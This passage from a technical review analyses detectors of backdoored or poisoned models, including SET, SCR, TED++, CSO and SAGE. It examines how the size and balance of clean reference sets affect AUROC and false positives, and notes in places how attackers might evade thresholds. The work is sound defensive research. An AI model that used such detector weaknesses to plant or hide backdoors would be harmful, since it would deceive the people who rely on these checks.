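| 1,000 | 95.1% | 84.8% |
| 1,200 | 44.5% | 62.1% |
| 1,500 | 70.1% | 74.7% |

The figures for 1,000 prompts equal the averages over the five attacks, so the other rows are presumably averages over the same attacks. The ablation gives one pair of figures per size, without repeated runs, a measure of spread, or a breakdown by attack.

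Li and colleagues say the trend is not monotonic. They argue that too few prompts fail to characterise normal responses, that too many can enlarge the normal region, and that 1,000 gives the best balance of coverage, compactness and efficiency. A larger set is less efficient because each reference prompt needs one ordinary run and five scaled runs of the first denoising steps, so 1,000 prompts need 6,000 short runs.

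Under this account, detection should peak only once, then worsen beyond 1,000 prompts as more variety enlarges the region. Yet AUROC is about 26 percentage points higher with 1,500 prompts than with 1,200. A second source of improvement might explain the recovery, but Li and colleagues don't identify one.

The drop at 1,200 is also too large to come only from EvilEdit and IBA, the two attacks that SET detects poorly. If SET had kept its AUROC of more than 99% on the other three, its average would have been at least 59.8%, even with a score of zero on those two. The actual average was 44.5%, so SET must have become much worse at detecting at least one attack that it had detected almost perfectly with 200 fewer prompts.

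### Why a wider radius can't lower AUROC

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so changing only the radius can't affect it. Doubling R after training would make SET flag fewer prompts, but every prompt's score would stay the same.

Increasing the reference set from 1,000 to 1,200 must therefore have changed the standardisation, the centre or the encoder. The radius can affect the ranking only indirectly, by determining during training which clean vectors count as outside and therefore influence the encoder's weights.

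An AUROC below 50% is also hard to explain by an overly large region alone, because it means that poisoned prompts tend to lie closer to the clean centre than clean prompts do. This could happen if the trigger makes responses unusually uniform and the encoder places them near c, like the poison in the two-cluster example, which lay midway between the clean clusters.

Greater variety could still harm the ranking by inflating the standard deviations in the first step or by leading the encoder to discard a direction that the trigger uses. Li and colleagues may be right that variety can hurt SET, but to support this, their ablation would need to show that variety changed and that the standard deviations or the encoder changed with it.

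### How much variety could 200 prompts add?

The ablation varied only the number of prompts. It did not compare, for example, 1,000 similar prompts with 1,000 diverse ones, or 1,000 prompts with 1,500 that had the same mix of subjects. If the larger sets were drawn at random from the same collection of captions, they would have been about equally varied.

Consider a cluster that makes up a share p of clean prompts. The chance that it is missing from the first 1,000 but appears among the next 200 is

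(1 − p)^1000 × (1 − (1 − p)^200)

This peaks at about 6.7%, when p is about 0.09%. A cluster that rare would supply only about one of the 1,200 prompts. Many rare clusters exist, so some new ones would probably appear, but together they would make up a small part of the set.

Standardisation would also barely change. With random draws, the typical error in a feature's mean is 3.2% of its standard deviation for 1,000 prompts and 2.9% for 1,200. A single new prompt would have to lie about 60 standard deviations from the mean to double a feature's standard deviation. Squared differences can have long tails, so large outliers are possible, but the ablation results list none.

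The extra prompts might have come from a different part of the collection, and variety could then have changed more. But that change would be due to the choice of prompts, and there would be nothing special about 1,000 as a reference-set size.

### Luck and training length

The detectors fitted at different reference-set sizes ranked the test prompts differently, and the differences are too large for random error in the test set to explain. With 500 clean and 500 poisoned prompts, the standard error of an AUROC near 50% is about 1.8 percentage points, and averaging over five attacks makes it smaller.

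SET's encoder normally starts with random weights, and SET computes its fixed centre from the untrained encoder's output. Two fits to the same 1,000 prompts could therefore have different centres and produce different rankings. With only one reported result per size, we can't separate the effect of n from random variation between fits.

The other ablations make it a serious possibility that the default configuration scored well by luck. Li and colleagues tried 18 alternatives to it, including the four other reference-set sizes. The alternatives averaged an AUROC of 48.5%, compared with 95.1% for the default. The highest reached 77.6%, and ten were below 50%. Using every layer instead of the selected ones lowered AUROC to 64.7%, and removing self-attention scaling lowered it to 33.8%. Either the default is at a sharp peak in every setting at once, or the results vary greatly between fits.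 A few repeated runs with different starting weights would help distinguish these possibilities.

Training length may also have differed between sizes. If every fit used the same batch size and number of passes through its reference set, the fit with 1,500 prompts updated the encoder 50% more times than the fit with 1,000. Li and colleagues don't report holding the number of updates constant.

The performance of similar detectors depends on when training stops. *Deep Random Projection Outlyingness for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2021) found that their AUROC either levelled off or peaked and then fell within 50 passes through the data. It reports results from the pass that did best on a validation set, averaged over 30 random starts. A defender with only clean prompts can average over starts but can't choose the best pass by AUROC, because AUROC requires poisoned examples.

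Li and colleagues also don't report the fitted radius, or the coverage of new clean prompts, for any reference-set size. The radius alone wouldn't show whether the region had grown. If an encoder doubled every distance from the centre, the radius would double, but SET would accept the same prompts. A useful comparison would hold coverage constant and measure the region's size relative to the spread of the clean vectors.

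### Another group's test of SET

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, tested SET with 1,000 clean prompts against 15 versions of ten attacks. They were comparing it with a detector of their own, so they had less incentive to tune it, but they gave every method the same prompts. Five of the attacks are those that Li and colleagues used, three of them in two versions:

| Attack | AUROC, Li and colleagues | AUROC, Liu and Zhang |
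|---|---:|---:|
| Rickrolling | 99.6% | 96.0% and 86.5% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.6% | 99.2% and 92.4% |
| BadT2I | 99.9% | 99.9% and 67.5% |
| EvilEdit | 83.4% | 64.1% |
| IBA | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The new results are mostly lower, but SET still ranked poisoned prompts above clean ones more often than not in every case. Its good performance with 1,000 prompts was therefore not just the result of one lucky fit. The second test used only that reference-set size, so it can't confirm the drop at 1,200.

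Over all 15 versions, SET's AUROC averaged 79.5%, compared with 86.8% for the detector NaviT2I. In the original experiments, SET had beaten NaviT2I by about 10 points. Part of that advantage may come from choosing SET's settings on the same five attacks used for its main results. The newer test also included attacks on LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt an image generator, and SET did poorly on these.

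### Good ranking, badly placed boundary

On IBA, SET ranked the prompts well but put the boundary in the wrong place. Its AUROC was 92.9%, but its accuracy was only 64.9%. If clean and poisoned scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, that AUROC would allow an accuracy of about 85% at the best threshold.

Accuracy doesn't show whether the boundary was too loose or too tight. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned prompts, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and coverage. An accuracy of 64.9% means the false positive rate and the share of poisoned prompts missed add up to 70.2%. SET could have missed 70.2% of poisoned prompts with no false positives, or flagged 70.2% of clean prompts without missing any poisoned ones.

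AUROC rules out the cases in between. Every clean prompt that SET flags has a higher score than every poisoned prompt it misses, so all these pairs are in the wrong order. Therefore

false positive rate × share of poisoned prompts missed ≤ 1 − AUROC

The right-hand side is 7.1% for IBA. Two rates that add up to 70.2% and whose product is at most 7.1% must be very unequal, with one at least 58% and the other no more than about 12%. The normal model gives an example of each kind:

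| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Too high | 30% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Best for accuracy | 85% | 15% | 85% |
| Too low | 99.5% | 70% | 65% |

The high threshold is much more likely. SET made errors on 0.7% of the BadT2I test prompts, so it flagged at most 1.4% of the clean ones, even if every error was a false positive. The same calculation gives upper limits of 4.2% for Rickrolling and 6.2% for VillanDiffusion. SET fits a new region for each compromised model, so its false positive rate could differ on IBA, but a rate of 58% or more would be surprising because the clean prompts came from the same collection.

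Liu and Zhang report missed poisoned prompts and false positives separately. Against IBA, SET caught 65.8% of poisoned prompts and flagged 7.6% of clean ones, for an accuracy of 79.1%. This accuracy is 14 points higher than in the original experiment, even though the AUROC was nearly 5 points lower. Across the 15 attack versions, SET's detection rate ranged from 15.6% to 100%, while its false positive rate stayed between 5.6% and 10.2%. In 12 versions, SET missed a larger share of poisoned prompts than the share of clean prompts it flagged.

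A defender could replace R² with a threshold calibrated on held-out clean prompts. In the normal example, SET would then catch about 67% of poisoned prompts at a 5% false positive rate, more than twice as many as with the high threshold. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix the ranking at 1,200 prompts, where most attacks would remain hard to detect at any useful threshold.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of separate calibration. Its detector, NDDL, learns how an image normally changes from one denoising step to the next. NDDL standardises its features with medians, which extreme samples affect less than means, and sets its threshold at the mean score of separate clean prompts plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

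NDDL's accuracy and AUROC are both between 96% and 100% for five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5, but this may not be evidence that calibration closes the gap. The two measures never differ by more than 1.1 points for any of the five detectors in that comparison, including weak ones. This would happen if AUROC were calculated from the yes-or-no verdicts instead of the scores, because it then equals accuracy when there are equal numbers of clean and poisoned prompts. If so, the figures can't show how well the threshold uses the scores.

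## Detectors that keep improving as clean samples are added

SET did best with 1,000 clean prompts and worse with more. Four other detectors mostly improved with more clean samples, though none of the tests used enough samples to rule out a later decline. The SCR test is the most informative because Yang and colleagues tried seven reference-set sizes, measured detection and false positives separately, and replaced the parts of the method one at a time.

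### Rebuilding each sample from its own class

To examine an image in the suspect training set, SCR takes its feature vector h and K clean reference vectors h₁, …, h_K with the same label, then chooses weights α₁, …, α_K to

minimise ‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ Σ αⱼ², subject to αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ αⱼ = 1

The weighted average Σ αⱼhⱼ estimates the image's clean features, and subtracting it from h leaves the residual. The λ term penalizes putting most of the weight on one or two references. If λ were very large, every weight would be 1/K, and SCR would subtract the same class average from every image.

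Suppose the first of two features varies naturally within a class, for instance with camera angle, and the second responds to the trigger. The references are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), a clean image is at (8, 0) and a poisoned one is at (5, 2). Subtracting the class average, (5, 0), leaves a residual of length 3 for the clean image and 2 for the poisoned one, so the clean image looks more suspicious. With individual weights and λ = 0, SCR rebuilds the clean image exactly, as 20% of the first reference and 80% of the second. The poisoned image keeps its residual of (0, 2), because no mixture of the references has a second feature above zero.

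### A shift shared by many residuals

To find a direction in which many residuals shift together, SCR models the residuals r of each class as a mixture of two groups:

p(r) = (1 − π) N(r; 0, I) + π N(r; u, I)

N(r; 0, I) is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1 in every direction, and describes images that the references explain well. The second Gaussian is centred on u, the shared shift, and π is the fraction of images that belong to it. SCR estimates u and π by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which residuals belong to the shifted group and recalculating the group's centre.

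Harmless variety can also produce a shared shift, so SCR next compares the classes. It divides the length of each class's u by √d, where d is the number of features, and measures how many median absolute deviations the result lies above the median across classes. Suppose the median shift is 0.12 and half the classes lie within 0.01 of it. A class at 0.30 then scores 18, which is above the default cutoff of 10, so SCR examines its images. This screening relies on the attack having a single target class, because an attacker who targeted most of the classes would raise the median itself.

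SCR scores each image in a suspicious class by the component of its residual r along u. Under the mixture model, the log ratio of the two Gaussian densities is u · r − ‖u‖²/2, so this score ranks images by how strongly they appear to belong to the shifted group. SCR flags images that score above a Student-t limit calculated from the references.

Using the shared direction greatly improves detection. Suppose clean residuals have 1,000 independent features with variance 1, and the trigger shifts them by 5 units. The squared length of a clean residual averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, and the trigger adds only 25. Along the direction of the shift, the trigger adds 5 to a score with a standard deviation of 1. When Yang and colleagues scored images by the length of the whole residual instead, detection fell from 99.71% to 70.23% on CIFAR-10, from 99.87% to 15.97% on CIFAR-100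 (small photographs in 100 classes), and from 99.81% to 25.48% on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

An input screen that sees one input at a time can't estimate this direction, so SCR's results are a poor guide to how such a screen would perform with the same references.

### False positives in the attacked class

With 30 references per class, SCR detected at least 98% of the poisoned images in every test. The tests covered twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The best of the eight competing detectors averaged 85.95% on CIFAR-10, 68.82% on CIFAR-100 and 87.00% on Tiny ImageNet. SCR's average false positive rates on the three collections were 1.96%, 0.43% and 0.23%, respectively. On unpoisoned versions of the collections, no class passed the screening, so SCR removed nothing.

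The false positive rate within the attacked class can be far higher than those low overall rates and the nominal 1%. A rate of 1.96% on CIFAR-10 amounts to about 960 clean images. If all of them come from the attacked class, which was the only one to pass the screening in a case study by Yang and colleagues, SCR discards nearly a fifth of that class's 5,000 clean images. The same calculation gives about two-fifths for CIFAR-100 and nearly half for Tiny ImageNet, where each class has 500 training images.

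Without the screening, SCR filters every class, and its average false positive rate rises to 47.07% on CIFAR-10, 56.22% on CIFAR-100 and 63.03% on Tiny ImageNet, while detection barely changes. This confirms that the threshold itself flags many clean images. The screening keeps the overall rate low only by limiting how many classes SCR filters.

Yang and colleagues attribute these errors to how SCR finds the shared direction. SCR fits the direction to the images it is inspecting, so it may pick up accidental patterns that the references lack. Suppose 500 clean residuals are pure noise, with 2,000 features of variance 1, and SCR uses their average as the direction. This average has length of about √(2,000/500) = 2, so the inspected images score 2 units higher on average than new clean references do. About 31% of them exceed a limit set 2.5 standard deviations above the reference average. With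 5,000 images, the difference is 0.63 units and about 3% exceed the limit.

Adding clean reference images wouldn't correct this bias, because it comes from the inspected images. Finding the direction from one half of a class and scoring the other half would remove the part of the bias caused by random noise, but natural subgroups that appear in both halves could still cause false positives.

The lost images have a modest effect on the final classifier. After Yang and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Accuracy on clean images of the target class was 92.95% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.26% when they removed exactly the poisoned images. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 86.33% and 89.89%.

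### Absorbing natural variety

To find out how much the individual weights matter, Yang and colleagues replaced them with simpler estimates of each image's clean features and left the other steps unchanged. These are the average detection rates:

| What SCR subtracts from each vector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Individually weighted average | 99.71% | 99.87% | 99.81% |
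| Average of all references in the class | 90.51% | 77.48% | 44.44% |
| Average of the five nearest references | 80.08% | 88.36% | 65.56% |
| Nearest reference | 18.13% | 0% | 0% |

Subtracting the class average leaves the natural variation within a class in the residuals, where it can hide the trigger. Subtracting the nearest reference does worse because it adds the peculiarities of one image. If clean vectors vary independently around the class centre with variance σ² in each feature, subtracting another clean vector chosen at random raises the variance to 2σ². Subtracting the average of five gives 1.2σ², and the average of 30 gives 1.03σ². With many features, even the nearest of 30 references may be almost as far away as a random one.

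The simpler estimates also had lower false positive rates, at most 0.58%, but this may be because fewer classes passed the screening. The nearest reference flagged no clean or poisoned images on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, which suggests that no class passed.

### Could the reconstruction absorb the poison?

A reconstruction flexible enough to reproduce any clean image might also reproduce poisoned ones. In the two-feature example, adding a clean reference at (5, 4) would let SCR rebuild the poisoned image at (5, 2) exactly, by giving the new reference a weight of 50% and the other two 25% each.

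If λ is zero, adding a reference never lengthens a residual, because SCR can give that reference a weight of zero. Adding references therefore shortens the residuals of both clean and poisoned images. Detection improves as long as the clean residuals shrink faster than the poisoned ones, and declines if the references begin to reproduce the trigger's effect.

The restrictions on the weights make this less likely. With unrestricted weights, SCR could scale and subtract references, and it could reproduce any vector once it had as many linearly independent references as features. Weights that are non-negative and sum to one confine the reconstruction to the space between the references. Fifty references also differ from one another in at most 49 directions. If the feature space has 1,000 dimensions and the trigger shifts the features in a random direction, those 49 directions contain on average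 about 5% of the shift's squared length.

But a trigger's shift doesn't have to point in a random direction. The riskiest trigger is one that resembles something natural in the target class. BAAT, an attack Yang and colleagues tested, uses a meaningful attribute of the image as its trigger, and SCR caught every BAAT image on all three collections.

Attacks that keep the original labels are also a demanding test. With a correct label, the references can explain everything in the image except the trigger, whereas if an attacker relabels a cat as an aeroplane, SCR has to rebuild it from aeroplanes, and the cat's own features may remain in the residual along with the trigger. SCR detected at least 99.96% of the poisoned images in the four attacks on CIFAR-10 that kept the original labels. These results are good evidence that 30 references per class don't absorb the triggers tested, but little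 evidence of whether several thousand would.

### From 3 to 50 references per class

Yang and colleagues tested SCR with 3, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 references per class. Detection was poor with very few references, improved steadily and largely levelled off at around 30, while the false positive rate kept falling up to 50. Unlike SET, SCR showed no peak in either measure within this range.

Yang and colleagues suggest that results are poor with few references because the set covers too little of the variety within a class and the threshold is unreliable. The threshold alone could explain much of the early improvement, because the multiplier in the Student-t limit falls steeply up to about 30 references and changes little after that.

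A slightly lower limit would flag more clean images, so it can't explain why false positives keep falling. The most likely cause is better coverage. Going from 30 random references to 50 cuts the chance of missing a cluster that makes up 5% of clean images from 21% to 8%, and SCR can rebuild images from a cluster more closely when the references include an example from it.

Fifty references per class is 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for Tiny ImageNet, but in both cases SCR rebuilds each image from only 50 references. SET fits all 1,000 of its prompts together, so comparing that number with SCR's 10,000 images would be misleading.

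### Following an input through the layers

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) screens inputs to a trained model with even fewer clean samples. At each layer, the detector sorts all the clean samples by distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one in the class the model predicts. A clean photograph of a frog should have another frog close by in most layers. A poisoned photograph of a truck that the model calls a frog may lie among the trucks at early layers, where the nearest frog will be far down the list.

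An earlier detector, TED, uses only these ranks. They can be misleading, because a poisoned input far from all the clean samples still has a nearest one, which may belong to the predicted class. TED++ therefore compares the input's distance to the nearest sample of the predicted class with the distances between that sample and its neighbours, by default the nearest half of the class's clean samples. If the input's distance is larger than all of these, TED++ gives it the worst possible rank for that layer. TED++ then uses principal component analysis to learn how ranks normally vary from layer to layer, and gives a high anomaly score to an input whose ranks don't fit that pattern.

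Average AUROC over nine attacks rose each time the reference set grew. With 2, 5, 10 and 20 clean images per class, TED++ averaged 94.6%, 96.7%, 98.5% and 99.2% on CIFAR-10, and 87.8%, 95.8%, 96.6% and 98.0% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. TED gained more because it started much lower, rising from 69.2% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.0% to 95.2% on GTSRB.

Against some attacks, detection got worse as clean images were added. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of TED++ against the Ada-Blend attack fell from 96.2% with two images per class to 93.1% with five, then recovered. A dip of that size could easily be chance. All the CIFAR-10 AUROCs are multiples of 1/2,500, as they would be if Le and colleagues had used 50 clean and 50 poisoned test inputs, and the standard error would then be about two percentage points. Chance in the test set is a less convincing explanation for TED, whose AUROC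 against the warping attack WaNet dropped from 96.5% to 75.6% when the number of clean images per class rose from five to ten. The particular images added may have affected that result.

TED++ could in principle perform worse with a much larger clean set. The distance limit at each layer comes from a fixed fraction of the class, so it should stabilise as samples are added. TED++ would then resemble the nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed radius. Inputs that a trigger moves far from all clean data would still exceed the limit, but inputs it moves only slightly might not. Twenty images per class are too few to test this.

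Le and colleagues also found that TED++ could fail if the limit was based on more than 90% of the class and the clean samples included outliers, because a single distant sample can widen the limit. A limit based on less than half of the class was overly sensitive.

### Clean samples as features to ignore

A detector can also use clean samples to test a whole model rather than individual inputs. MMBD, an existing whole-model detector, needs no clean samples. For each class, it searches for an artificial input that maximises the margin between the model's score for that class and the highest score it gives any other class. The attacker's target class often has an unusually large maximum margin, but a class with very distinctive natural features may have one too.

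*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) introduces CSO, a method that can be added to several existing detectors. It uses a few clean images from each class to identify that class's natural features, then penalises inputs with similar features during the detector's search. A clean class should then lose most of its margin, while a backdoored class keeps the part that comes from the trigger.

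The evaluation used ten clean models and ten trained with each attack, and ran the detector five times on each model. A backdoored model counts as detected only if the detector also identifies the right target class. The mixed-label attack is a version of BadNets that also puts the trigger on correctly labelled images of other classes, so that the backdoor affects fewer unintended inputs.

| Clean images per class | Clean models flagged | BadNets models detected | Mixed-label models detected |
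|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (MMBD alone) | 14% | 66% | 40% |
| 1 | 30% | 84% | 44% |
| 5 | 8% | 96% | 68% |
| 10 | 4% | 96% | 70% |
| 50 | 6% | 98% | 66% |
| 100 | 0% | 96% | 72% |

One clean image per class raised detection but doubled the false positive rate compared with using none. A single image probably represents a class's natural features poorly, so the penalty suppresses them unevenly and a clean class can stand out. Five images gave most of the improvement. The fluctuations beyond five are too small to interpret, because each percentage comes from 50 runs on only ten models.

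### A larger and more varied training set

In *Enhanced Consistency Bi-directional GAN (CBiGAN) for Malware Anomaly Detection*, Wijayasiri, Fok and Thing (2025) looked for malicious programs rather than backdoors, but their detector also learns only from clean samples. It converts each program's bytes into an image and trains a neural network to compress and reconstruct the images of harmless programs. Its anomaly score combines reconstruction errors with differences in the features that a second network extracts.

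Increasing the training set from 3,798 to 15,000 harmless programs raised the AUROC from 81.6% to 86.4%. Training on the larger set with two other random seeds gave 85.5% and 86.1%, so the improvement is probably not due to the choice of seed, although only one result is reported for the smaller set. Each figure is the best reached during training, and a defender can't identify that point without malware samples.

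The clean set grew in size and variety at the same time, so their effects can't be separated in this experiment. All 11,202 extra programs, about three-quarters of the larger set, came from a different collection than the test programs. Wijayasiri and colleagues say the added variety helps to reduce false positives, but they don't report the false positive rate for each size. Even with the larger set, catching 95% of the malware meant flagging more than 40% of the harmless programs.

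The AUROC rose for six of nine malware families from another collection, with the largest gain for Vundo, from 21.8% to 72.4%. It fell for the other three by between 0.6 and 4.3 percentage points, ending below 50% in each case. Wijayasiri and colleagues warn that autoencoders, a related type of network, can learn to reconstruct anomalies too well when their training data are diverse. The three declines are consistent with that problem, but they are small and come from single runs.

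### Earlier detectors that need few clean samples

Several earlier detectors use clean samples in ways that leave little room for the normal region to grow. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduced AGPD, which needs only one clean sample per class. For every training image, AGPD calculates the direction in which the features would have to change to raise the score of the image's class, then measures the angle between this direction and the clean sample's. These directions differ between poisoned and clean images in the target class, so the angles in that class are more widely spread than those in other classes.

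AGPD then compares each image in that class with two extremes, the clean sample and the image that points furthest from it. Its closeness score is

(1 − cos b) / ((1 − cos b) + (1 − cos a))

where a is the angle to the clean sample and b is the angle to the far extreme. An image with cos a = 0.9 and cos b = −0.2 scores 0.92 and stays. One with cos a = −0.1 and cos b = 0.95 scores 0.04, below the threshold of 0.05, so AGPD removes it. The clean sample works like a compass needle here, and AGPD has no region to enlarge. Having more samples to choose from could help the defender avoid an untypical one.

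Yuan and colleagues gave AGPD ten clean samples per class and poisoned 10% of the training data in most of their main tests. Yang and colleagues gave it 30 per class but mostly poisoned only 1% or 5% of the data. The extra samples didn't make up for the weaker signal. AGPD detected an average of 71% of poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and missed nearly all of them in three attacks that kept the original labels.

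*IBD-PSC* (2024) detects poisoned inputs from the model's behaviour instead of a description of clean features. It amplifies some of the model's parameters and checks whether the prediction stays confident, which happens more often for poisoned inputs. Clean samples can help calibrate such a detector, but they don't define a region in feature space. BaDExpert, by Xie and colleagues, uses its clean images to retrain a copy of the model with deliberately wrong labels. The copy no longer performs its ordinary task well but keeps the backdoor, so comparing its predictions with the original model's reveals poisoned inputs.

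### Why the curves differ

The effect of extra clean samples depends largely on what the detector does with them:

| Detector | Use of clean samples | Sizes tried | Missed attacks | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | Rebuild each image and set the threshold | 3 to 50 per class | Fall, then level off near 30 | Still falling at 50 |
| TED++ | Supply neighbours, a distance limit and normal rank patterns | 2 to 20 per class | Not reported by size; average AUROC rises | Not reported by size |
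| MMBD with CSO | Identify natural features to ignore | 1 to 100 per class | Fall from 16% to 4% for BadNets and from 56% to 28% for mixed-label | Fall from 30% to 0% of clean models |
| Malware detector | Train the network | 3,798 and 15,000 in total | Not reported by size; AUROC rises | Not reported by size |

An average becomes more precise as samples are added, but each new sample helps less. If a feature of clean images has a standard deviation of σ, the typical error in its estimated average is 0.32σ with ten images and 0.10σ with 100. The penalty in CSO is an average over the clean images of a class, which probably explains why CSO improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

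A stricter version of CSO would eventually fail as clean samples were added. To explain the idea, Yang, Miller and Kesidis describe an idealised detector that searches only in directions at right angles to every clean vector in the class. Each independent vector removes one direction from the search. With 1,000 features, 100 independent clean vectors leave about 90% of the squared length of a randomly oriented trigger, and 900 leave about 10%. With 1,000, no directions remain and the detector can't find any backdoor. The practical version avoids this by averaging the similarities instead of excluding every clean direction.

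When clean samples are used only to set a threshold, adding more reduces the random error in the false positive rate without changing how the detector ranks inputs. The effect of adding more is harder to predict when they train a neural network, because each new sample can change the features as well as the boundary. SET and the malware detector both train a neural network on clean samples, but with more of them SET reportedly got worse and the malware detector improved.

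SCR and TED++ could each start to accept poisoned inputs if the references around those inputs became dense enough, but their tests stopped at 50 and 20 samples per class, respectively. The malware experiment used only two reference set sizes, so it would have missed a peak between them or a decline beyond 15,000. The CSO test, at 100 images per class, covers the widest range relative to its starting point, and CSO's method of averaging clean images gives less reason to expect a decline. SCR would be easy to test further because CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, 20 times as many references as Yang and colleagues tried.

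## Which clean samples are in the set

Two reference sets of the same size can produce very different numbers of false positives, depending on which clean samples they contain. A balanced set of 20 clean images can be more useful to a defender than a larger set that omits a class. A hundred images from the camera that will supply the detector's inputs may also be more useful than a thousand from a different camera.

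### Balancing the classes

The most direct measurement of this effect comes from *SAGE*, the filter that compares training images with a few verified ones. For CIFAR-10, it normally uses two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. With clean images balanced this way, it wrongly removed about 180 to 220 of the 49,500 clean training images, compared with about 1,500 to 2,200 when the clean images were drawn at random regardless of class. With unbalanced sets, it also needed about five verified poisoned images, rather than two, to find most of the poison.

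In the same paper's main results, the balanced set has more false positives, between about 350 and 500 on the same three attacks. Even the highest of these counts is only a third of the lowest count for random sampling.

Random sampling does badly with so few images because it often leaves out whole classes. Twenty random draws from ten equally common classes miss at least one class 79% of the time. To see why a missing class matters, consider the score that *SAGE* gives an image x:

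score(x) = Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j)) over poisoned j / Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j)) over all verified j

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two feature vectors, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The filter removes an image from the training set if it scores 0.5 or more. Suppose τ is 13, both verified poisoned images are aeroplanes, and two of the 20 clean references are aeroplanes. A clean training image of an aeroplane has a similarity of 0.7 to each clean aeroplane reference, 0.6 to each poisoned one and 0.1 to every other reference. It scores 0.21 and stays. If none of the 20 clean references is an aeroplane, the same image scores 0.99 and the filter removes it.

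*SAGE* relies on poisoned references here, so it isn't a pure one-class method, and the size of the effect may be different for a pure one-class detector. But such a detector would also tend to flag inputs from a class missing from the clean set, as it does with inputs from a missing cluster.

Class balance is only part of what matters in choosing references. *SAGE* trains its feature network to classify images from 100 classes by comparing them with labelled references. Accuracy on clean test images was 51.7% with 22 references, 63.9% with 100, 73.5% with 200 and 68.7% with 500. The paper attributes this pattern to class coverage. That explains the poor result with 22 references, which cover only about a fifth of the classes. But one reference per class is enough to cover all 100, so coverage can't explain why accuracy peaked at 200.

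### Mixing clean data from several sources

Harmless examples can also look suspicious because of the other examples in the collection. *TraceGuard* ranks image-text pairs by how unusual they are within a training collection, then chooses a fraction to remove. In one test it filtered collections that contained no poison, so every removal was a false positive. The four sources were CC3M (images and captions from the web), the COCO training set, the COCO validation set, and CIRR (a collection for image retrieval), and a mixture of them contained equal numbers of examples from each.

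| Source | Removed when filtered alone | Removed from the mixture |
|---|---:|---:|
| CC3M | 5.0% | 41.4% |
| COCO training set | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| COCO validation set | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| CIRR | – | 25.8% |
| Whole mixture | – | 20.0% |

Mixing the sources raised the removal rate for CC3M about eightfold, while the rate for the COCO training set fell. A defender who saw only the overall rate of 20% wouldn't know that the filter was discarding two-fifths of one source.

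The overall rates partly reflect how the filter works. *TraceGuard* picks its initial removal fraction from a fixed list and uses the smallest fraction if no group of examples stands out clearly enough. Removals of almost exactly 5%, 10% and 20% probably come from that list.

*TraceGuard* compares each example with the rest of the collection it is filtering rather than with a trusted reference set, so the test doesn't show what happens when a defender adds a source to such a set. Adding CC3M to the references of a one-class detector would more likely reduce false positives on CC3M, because the detector would learn to treat such examples as normal. The test is still a reason to measure a one-class detector's false positives separately for each source.

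### A separate threshold for each class

A single threshold can produce very different false-positive rates across classes. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) studied detectors of unfamiliar images, with one threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images overall. On CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour detector flagged 1.2% of the images in one class and 11.6% in another. On German traffic signs, a one-class SVM flagged none of the images in its best class and 99.2% in its worst.

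The overall false positive rate is the average of the class rates, weighted by how common each class is:

overall rate = Σ p_k f_k

where p_k is the share of clean inputs in class k and f_k is that class's false positive rate. If the mix of classes changes, the overall rate changes too, even though the images within each class look the same as before. A week of inputs drawn entirely from the worst CIFAR-10 class would produce more than twice the intended number of false alarms.

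Guarrera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each class that the classifier can predict. With these thresholds, false positive rates ranged from 5.0% to 6.7% across traffic sign classes. On CIFAR-10, the rates had a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points across classes. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 points with 1,000 test images per class, so the thresholds were almost certainly set on the same images used to measure the rates. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of the problem with a single threshold than of how well separate thresholds work on new inputs.

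Setting a separate threshold for each class can improve detection in some classes and weaken it in others. Suppose clean scores average 10 in class A and 20 in class B, with standard deviations of 1 and 4, and the two classes are equally common. If the scores are normally distributed, a single threshold of 28.2 gives a 1% false positive rate, with all the false positives in class B. A poisoned input assigned to class A with a score of 18 passes, although it is eight standard deviations above that class's average. Separate 1% thresholds would be 12.3 for A and 29.3 for B. They catch that input but miss a poisoned input in class B that scores 29, which the single threshold would catch.

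When each class has its own threshold, a successful backdoor trigger determines which threshold applies, because it makes the model predict the attacker's target class. An attacker who knew the thresholds could target the class with the most varied clean inputs. In traffic-sign tests by Guarrera and colleagues, separate thresholds raised the share of unfamiliar images that the nearest-neighbour detector missed from 49% to 61%, but lowered the share that the one-class SVM missed from 83% to 66%.

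Setting a separate threshold for each class also divides the reference set. Suppose a defender has 300 clean calibration samples, 30 from each of ten classes, and wants a 1% false positive rate. With one threshold for all classes, the conformal rule sets it at the third-highest score. The actual false positive rate then averages 1.0% and falls between about 0.3% and 2.1% for 90% of calibration sets. With a separate threshold for each class, the same rule has 30 samples per threshold and can't flag any input at a 1% target.

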